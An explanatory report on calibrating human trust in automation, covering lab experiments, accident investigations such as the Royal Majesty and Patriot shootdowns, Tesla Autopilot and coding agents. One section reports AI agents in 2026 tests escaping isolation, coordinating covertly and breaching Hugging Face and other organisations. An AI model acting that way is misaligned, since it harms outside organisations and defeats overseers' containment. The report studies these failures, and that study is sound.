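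Another explanation is that some participants didn't believe there was a fire. Anyone who thought the smoke was part of the experiment would have seen no risk in following the robot, and may have done so out of politeness or curiosity. Researchers can't ethically test this with a real fire. The experiment is strong evidence that people will sometimes follow a machine that has recently failed, but weaker evidence that they would do so in real danger.

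### Generalising from one task to another

Users see a machine perform only some of the tasks they might give it, so they must guess about the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind these guesses the human generalisation function. It maps what people have seen a model get right or wrong to their beliefs about where else the model will succeed.

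To estimate this function, the researchers collected about 19,000 examples of people's generalisations across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions. Participants learned whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then reported how this changed their belief that the same respondent would answer another correctly. The researchers then trained programs that successfully predicted these changes, so people's generalisations must follow consistent patterns.

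Next, Vafa and colleagues used the predicted beliefs to work out which questions people would give each language model, and scored each model only on those questions. More capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A weak model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Its failures are obvious, so people use it for only 50 questions, of which it gets 49 right. A stronger model answers 80 correctly, including some very hard ones. This impresses people, so they use it for 90 questions, of which it gets 76 right and 14 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, the stronger model scores 62 points and the weaker model 48. If an error loses 5 points, the stronger model scores 6 and the weaker model 44.

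The result depends on simulated decisions about when to use a model, whereas real users could check answers or learn from their mistakes. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and people may overestimate newer models in different areas. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) supports the general idea, though it is not a direct replication. In its laboratory experiments, people treated an AI's failures on tasks that are easy for humans, and its successes on tasks that are hard for humans, as especially informative about its overall ability. This suggests one of the rules people use to judge what an AI can do.

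As with errors on easy cases, the rule works better for people than for machines, because machines can acquire hard abilities before easy ones. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't read a sentence. This doesn't mislead people, because they don't expect a calculator to read. Language models are more likely to mislead because they write like a knowledgeable person, which can lead people to judge them by human standards.

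A machine with abilities like a person's would be easier to predict but less useful as a partner. Suppose an officer is right in 80 cases out of 100 and her aid in 90. If the aid fails only in cases where she also fails, together they can get at most 90 right. If it fails only where she succeeds, they could get all 100 right by combining their answers perfectly. She can do this only if she learns where the aid fails, from experience or from someone who has tested it.

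### Telling people how accurate a machine is

Researchers have tried to correct people's expectations by telling them how good the machine is, and through many other interventions. Results were mixed in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Wischnewski and colleagues found that studies most often check only whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. If one machine is right 90% of the time and another 60%, people who expect 99% and 95% would pass this check although they overtrust both.

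In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach (2019) had participants predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy, from 60% to 95%, and the accuracy participants then observed. Both affected how much participants said they trusted the model and how often they changed their predictions to match it. The effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy.

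Relying on observed accuracy is sensible if the test conditions differed from the conditions of use. But a small number of cases gives an imprecise estimate. A model that is right 80% of the time will get 14 or fewer of 20 cases right, or 70% or less, about one time in five. If its makers had measured the 80% on thousands of similar cases, a user who relied on her own 20 cases instead would usually end up with a worse estimate.

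Even a perfectly accurate overall figure cannot improve an officer's resolution from one case to the next.

*Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 160 people supervised four simulated drones. Each drone identified targets automatically, and the operator could check its images before accepting the result. In one condition, all four drones were always right. In another, three were always right and the fourth was right 70% of the time. The researchers told only some of the operators how the drones performed.

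When one drone was faulty, operators who had been told about it were more accurate than those who had not. The informed operators also checked the faulty drone more often than the others and trusted it much less. The uninformed operators' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the drones, so they had apparently not worked out which one was faulty. Telling people about a particular drone therefore improved their performance and the functional specificity of their trust.

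The informed operators also checked the three perfect drones more often, and trusted them less, than informed operators whose drones were all perfect did. De Visser and colleagues call this spread of distrust the system-wide trust effect. Such distrust would make sense if the drones shared a defect, but here the extra checks only took time.

### Explaining limitations in advance

Advance information could also stop people from overreacting to a failure. Researchers at Ulm University tested this in a driving simulator with 47 people, who played a game on a tablet while an automated car drove them along a motorway. Before the drive, half the participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors and make the car stop safely at the roadside. They also experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The other half learned only that the car had a safe mode. During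 the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half of each group.

The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 for the people who experienced the malfunction:

| Information before the drive | Before the malfunction | Just after it | Later in the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Detailed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped and then recovered among people with little information, but it did not dip significantly among those with detailed information. Learning about the malfunction also did not significantly lower people's trust before the drive, which may reassure manufacturers who worry that disclosing malfunctions will put customers off.

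The groups in the table had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested the dip in each group separately. Finding a significant dip in one group and a non-significant dip in the other does not establish that the dips differed. The informed group had also experienced a malfunction during practice, so the information alone may not have produced the result.

It is also unclear whether the steadier trust was better calibrated. A driver who knows that the car sometimes stops for reflections has little reason to change how much she trusts it when she sees it do so. But the experiment did not measure how much trust the car deserved, or test whether informed drivers could tell when they needed to take over.

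Wischnewski and colleagues summarise a study by Khastgir and colleagues in which knowledge of a vehicle's capabilities and limitations increased trust in both high-capability and low-capability automated vehicles. It also reduced accidents with the low-capability ones. This reduction suggests that people had learned to use the weaker vehicles within their limits. Without the accident data, a researcher might have concluded from the trust ratings that the information had caused overtrust in those vehicles.

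The evidence on disclosing limitations is weaker for medical AI. Ventura and colleagues gave their 418 participants one of five introductions to the skin-cancer system. One had no examples, and three showed high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or both. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's prediction a lot.

Only the fifth introduction reliably changed how people rated individual predictions, compared with the introduction that had no examples. It had no reliable effect on their answers to a general trust questionnaire. People's trust was no different whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident. People showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases they judged, perhaps because they never learned which predictions were correct.

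The set of cases a participant saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience mattered more than advance information, but their measure of calibration probably inflates the 31% figure. Suppose everyone rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 without looking at it. People who saw a set on which the AI was 70% accurate would appear perfectly calibrated, while those who saw a set with 50% accuracy would be 20 points too high. The sets would explain all the variation in calibration even though nobody had learned anything from them. In the study, the sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, as one would expect if much of the 31% arose this way.

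### Displaying uncertainty

Unlike a warning before use, which describes the machine in general, a display of uncertainty can distinguish one answer from another. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) examined how well language models convey their uncertainty about each answer. They compared each model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read the answers and accompanying explanations.

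The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

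The researchers then reworded the explanations to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low, and both gaps narrowed. People became better at telling which answers were right, which is stronger evidence than a fall in average trust would have been. But they gave ratings rather than acting on the answers, so the experiment does not show how much their decisions would have improved.

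The level of detail in the display may also matter. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants could check its answers by following links or searching the web. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step in the argument, or red shading on individual words, darker for greater uncertainty.

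| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy or people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong.

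With the diagram, people searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% without a display, and clicked fewer links. They were also less confident in their final answers, at 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25, and did not save a significant amount of time. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. But it did not help them judge more accurately, so it is at least as likely that it simply discouraged checking.

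The results may differ partly because the uncertainty information differed in quality. Steyvers and colleagues matched their wording to confidence scores that distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the kind of scores that current methods produce, which are often too high for wrong answers. The three displays also used different methods of calculating uncertainty, so their effects can't be attributed to the level of detail alone.

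### Explanations and thinking first

An explanation might help people find errors by letting them check how the machine reached its answer. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model, and only some of them could see how the model calculated its estimate.

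People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing this also made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, probably because they had too much information to attend to. Predicting a machine's output is therefore different from predicting its errors, and only the second helps a user decide when to overrule it.

Explanations can work better when they make an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much people could gain by being right. A route drawn through a hard maze is much quicker to check than to find, whereas someone reading a written account of why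 an apartment is expensive still has to work out what the apartment is worth.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with three ways of doing this. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

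These measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation straight away. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the measures mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking. An officer made to wait could also become more suspicious of all advice, and so reject more correct answers.

Such measures can take considerable time. If an officer has to wait 30 seconds before seeing the machine's answer in each of 100 cases, she waits 50 minutes in total. If the wait helps her catch two more errors, she spends 25 minutes for each one. That could be worthwhile if the errors lead to collisions, but not if they only put a wrong vessel type in a logbook. A designer could reduce the total wait by imposing it only when the machine's confidence is low, provided that low confidence predicts errors.

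### Training on failures

Training can also show people how a machine fails before they have to rely on it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them experienced rare failures of the aid during training. They later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not, although many checks were still incomplete.

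More thorough checking can help an operator discover that a diagnosis is wrong, which general distrust does not. But 24 people are too few to measure reliably how often training prevents someone from accepting a rare wrong diagnosis. Every extra check also takes time, most of it spent on diagnoses that turn out to be right.

Training may work better when operators also receive information about the machine's current performance. de Visser and colleagues report that operators who received both feedback on the drones and training based on realistic scenarios had the best checking rates and response times. Operators can see from the feedback which drone needs attention, and they practice responding during the training. Combining the two is more likely to improve discrimination than a general warning that drones make mistakes.

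### Apologies after errors

Designers sometimes try to repair lost trust by having the machine apologise. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes. After each one, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained the mistake or promised to do better. None of these responses fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was after repeated mistakes. Denials worked least well, and the other three were about equally effective.

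Fully restoring trust would not have been desirable here anyway, because the robot kept making mistakes. An apology does not make a machine more accurate or help a user recognise the next error. An explanation can help the user do that if it is true and identifies the conditions that caused the mistake, and a promise is informative if somebody has fixed the fault. De Visser and colleagues recommend repairing trust when it is too low and dampening expectations when they are too high.

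## Evidence from systems in use

Trusting a machine too much in a laboratory study does not put anyone in danger, so evidence about real danger comes mostly from accident investigations. In these, experts start with a known failure and work back to what the machine did and what its users believed.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The passenger ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. Fifty-two minutes later, the cable from its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading alone. The autopilot could not detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

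The ship drifted off its track by about half a nautical mile an hour. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

The officers checked the ship's position, but all their checks depended on the same GPS receiver. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and heading data, the two positions were almost identical and the alarm did not sound. The master required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS.

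Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the rest of the evidence, because if the drift was steady, the gap should have been about 14 miles by then. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the systems.

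The ship's navigation system had worked well for three and a half years, so by ordinary measures it was reliable. It was not dependable, because one loose cable could corrupt the ship's computed position without an effective warning. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, where it displayed "DR" and "SOL" in very small type and sounded an alarm for one second. The installer had not connected a louder alarm.

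Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites. STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark, because the autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions.

The failure was unpredictable to the officers as well. They knew of one kind of GPS trouble, which made the radar map jump about and set off the alarm. Neither sign appeared, so they probably saw no reason to be suspicious.

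The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, together with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. Lookouts had reported unexpected lights and white water to the second officer, and he had told the master that he had seen a buoy when he had not. Trust in a machine does not explain that false report. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the agency's letter to the cruise line, adds that the ship's owner had not bought the training STN Atlas offered. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision, so he probably had very little experience of malfunctions.

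The NTSB's finding of overreliance describes the officers' behaviour. The NTSB was more tentative about their trust, writing only that they "may have believed" the GPS was reliable enough to make a second source unnecessary.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units killed three airmen by shooting down a British Tornado on 22 March and, as FlightGlobal (2004) reported, a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

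The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the classification rules as very broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq had. The aircraft also failed to answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

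The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the rules for self-defence allowed it. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

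John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the Patriot shootdowns and reported on it in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Operational tests had already shown the Army that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but this information was never included in the operators' training. Users continued to believe that the Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The crews therefore trusted the system too much, but their trust was consistent with what the Army had taught them.

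Before the second shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby to prevent another mistake. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that this was meant to let them take a second look before the system fired. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18 instead. This was a failure of predictability, since the officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would cause.

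An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. Hawley's own account could suffer from the same bias, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode and so had reason to see the accidents as inevitable. But he wrote that warning in 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, which makes it better evidence than an explanation made afterwards.

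The Patriot's error rate depends on whether it is measured per track fired on or per sortie flown. US units fired on 11 tracks, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The second figure makes the system look extremely accurate, but the first is closer to what an operator needs when deciding whether to fire. As with alarms for rare faults, many warnings can be false even when the error rate is very low.

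The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, clearly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. The board thought the largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. In NIST's terms, the Army had used the system outside the conditions for which it was valid.

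The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention, as experiments on complacency also found. He reports that the Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications but has not lengthened their training much. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to obtain it, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. Although the system had not changed, the military had moved from overreliance to something close to disuse within days.

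### Tesla's Autopilot

Accident reports cannot show how often the same behaviour ends safely. Suppose 90% of ships' crews never compare their GPS with a second source. If skipping the comparison made no difference to safety, about 90% of groundings would still involve crews who skipped it. The NTSB could trace how the missing check contributed to one grounding, but one accident is weak evidence of how many other crews rely on GPS in the same way.

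The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had many more cases when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489, for example because data were missing or another driver was at fault, and sorted the remaining 467 into three types. The last column of this table is an interpretation of what the drivers got wrong:

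| Type of crash | Number | What the driver probably misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 | Whether the car would respond to the obstacle |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 | Whether the car was still steering |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | Whether Autopilot could cope with the surface |

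Only the first and third types suggest overtrust in Autopilot's abilities. A driver who has switched off the automated steering without noticing may still judge accurately how well it works when it is on.

NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It blamed the gap on weak checks of driver attention combined with a system that encouraged confidence. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

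Earlier findings from the investigation show that those checks were weak because hands on the wheel are a poor measure of attention. According to The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation*, footage of crashes into emergency vehicles showed the hazard an average of eight seconds before impact, time enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel more than 200 metres. In 11 crashes the drivers took no evasive action in the final seconds, although the data indicated that their hands were on the wheel.

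NHTSA inferred the drivers' expectations mainly from crashes and its own evaluation of the cars. Its closing summary gives no crash rate per mile, so it does not show whether drivers crash more often with Autopilot than without it. The finding about the controls is stronger because NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems.

Tesla says Autopilot is a driver assistance system that requires supervision. In December 2023 it recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, and updated the software to improve the warnings. Tesla accepted in its recall report that the controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the blame for a fatal 2019 crash to Tesla and the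 rest to the driver.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had ruled the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

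Tesla sued to overturn the ruling four days before the California DMV cleared the company. Carscoops' *Tesla Complied With California Regulators Then Sued Them Anyway* (2026) quotes Tesla's complaint that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. The article also reports that Tesla has discontinued Autopilot itself in the US and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla disputes whether the department proved its case about consumers.

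A 2019 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety comes closer to measuring how much a system's name changes expectations than a ruling that the name is misleading. It asked drivers about the names of several assistance systems without identifying the manufacturers. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with at most 33% for any other name. The survey recorded opinions rather than driving, and owners may correct this belief with use, but the result is hard to explain if the name has no effect.

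### How people supervise coding agents

Unlike accident records, usage logs include sessions that end well. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before actions such as editing a file, but users can turn on automatic approval for all its actions.

New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions of experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve each step have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the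 agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This could be good calibration, or it could be complacency, in which people stop reading requests that nearly always turn out to be harmless. The interruption rate cannot distinguish the two because, like the switching rate in experiments on advice, it does not measure whether each intervention was right. A researcher would also need to know which turns needed an interruption.

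The comparison also cannot separate learning from selection, since people who distrusted the agent from the start are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Experienced users may also give the agent different work.

Some evidence from Anthropic supports the more favourable reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Calibrated users would be expected to supervise a machine less as it improves. But these users work for the company that makes the agent and reported the results.

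### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even experts who use a tool every day can be wrong about whether it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested this. Sixteen programmers did 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

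The developers predicted that AI would reduce their task time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The trial measured how the tools affected the developers' work, not how accurate the tools were, so it tests trust calibration only indirectly, through a belief that sensible reliance depends on. The developers' experience during the trial barely corrected that belief, probably because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. By contrast, an officer who follows a wrong identification may discover the error on seeing the ship later.

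The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgment. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and the result applied to unusually experienced people using the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 and reported early estimates in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

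METR considers these newer figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which people expected AI to help most. The developers' reluctance to work without AI is strong evidence that they rely on it, but the first trial gives reason not to assume that their expectations were right.

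### When reliance changes the user

The calculations about the ship's officer assumed that her accuracy stayed the same whatever aid she used. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) question this assumption in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system for detecting polyps.

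Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in only 22.4%. One explanation is that they had become used to its help and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, a doctor who trusted the AI exactly as much as it deserved could still overestimate how well she would do without it.

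The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without it in the first. Since randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions also differed. The loss of skill is plausible, but establishing it would require a trial that assigns doctors to periods with and without AI.

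### Agents that exceeded their limits

An organisation can also expect too much of a machine, or of the barriers around it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages.

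The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week after the test environment failed, the company's trust in it did not change, which in an individual operator would be called poor temporal specificity.

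Anthropic disclosed a similar problem at the end of July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April. The testers had expected the models' actions to stay inside the test.

These were failures of dependability and predictability rather than ability. The agents were capable, and some of what they did would have earned credit if done within the intended limits. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, a purpose their developers had not planned for. Better knowledge of how the agents behave under test, and barriers that did not depend on that behaviour, might have prevented the breaches, but more accurate answers would not have.

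OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. After another agent got past a restriction in September, it announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, and it later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Like the Air Force's order about the Patriot, these decisions cut reliance sharply after the organisation found its expectations were wrong. Readers cannot work out from the disclosures how often agents exceed their limits, because the developers chose what to publish and did not report how many comparable tests passed without incident. METR's involvement makes the account of the Hugging Face attack more credible than a company's report alone.

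### Trust as a military requirement

Armed forces need to find out whether soldiers trust a weapon too much before that trust leads to accidents. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) examines how the US military tries to deal with this problem. The paper comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and uses "calibration" in the same sense as Lee and See.

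One engineering approach tries to build trust into the system. Developers ask users what they need to know about a machine, write the answers into its requirements, design the machine to meet them and then test whether it does. In one example, a soldier drives in a supply convoy where some trucks have no driver. She needs to know what an unmanned truck will do when it meets an obstacle, so the requirements should include the ability to answer "what if" questions in language she understands.

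This lets a tester check predictability, but only in part, because a truck might answer every question correctly while the soldier misunderstands the answers or has no time to ask. A fuller test would compare soldiers' predictions of what the truck will do at a series of obstacles with what it does. Konaev and colleagues likewise consider the engineering necessary but not sufficient, and want more research on users, especially under operational conditions.

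According to an article by CSET, the word "trust" appeared in the descriptions of only 18 of 789 military research components on autonomy (about 2%) and 11 of 287 on AI (about 4%). Counting a word is a crude method, since a project can study how operators use a machine without mentioning trust. The article also quotes the manager of a programme in which an AI beat a fighter pilot in simulated combat. The manager said that the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", but that is the right aim only if pilots trust the AI too little.

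In experiments that paired infantry squads with unmanned vehicles, developers learned to include the AI when soldiers planned and rehearsed a mission, so that the soldiers could work out how far to trust it before they depended on it. The Patriot crews had also rehearsed, but they had mostly practiced routine drills.

A requirement is of little use if nobody can tell whether a unit has met it. Hawley recalls that for about 20 years air defence systems had to remain under "positive human control", but that nobody clearly defined the term. In practice, he writes, developers and users could claim to meet the requirement by having somebody sit at the controls.

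The Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop better methods of measuring trust. Its *Guidebook for the Development and TEVV of LAWS to Promote Trustworthiness* (2025) is for people who build and test autonomous weapons that use machine learning. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and LAWS for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The guidebook covers both the weapon's reliability and its operators' trust, so a programme that followed it would have to collect evidence about each. It is not yet known whether this produces operators whose trust is better calibrated. Finding out would require comparing units that train and test this way with units that do not.
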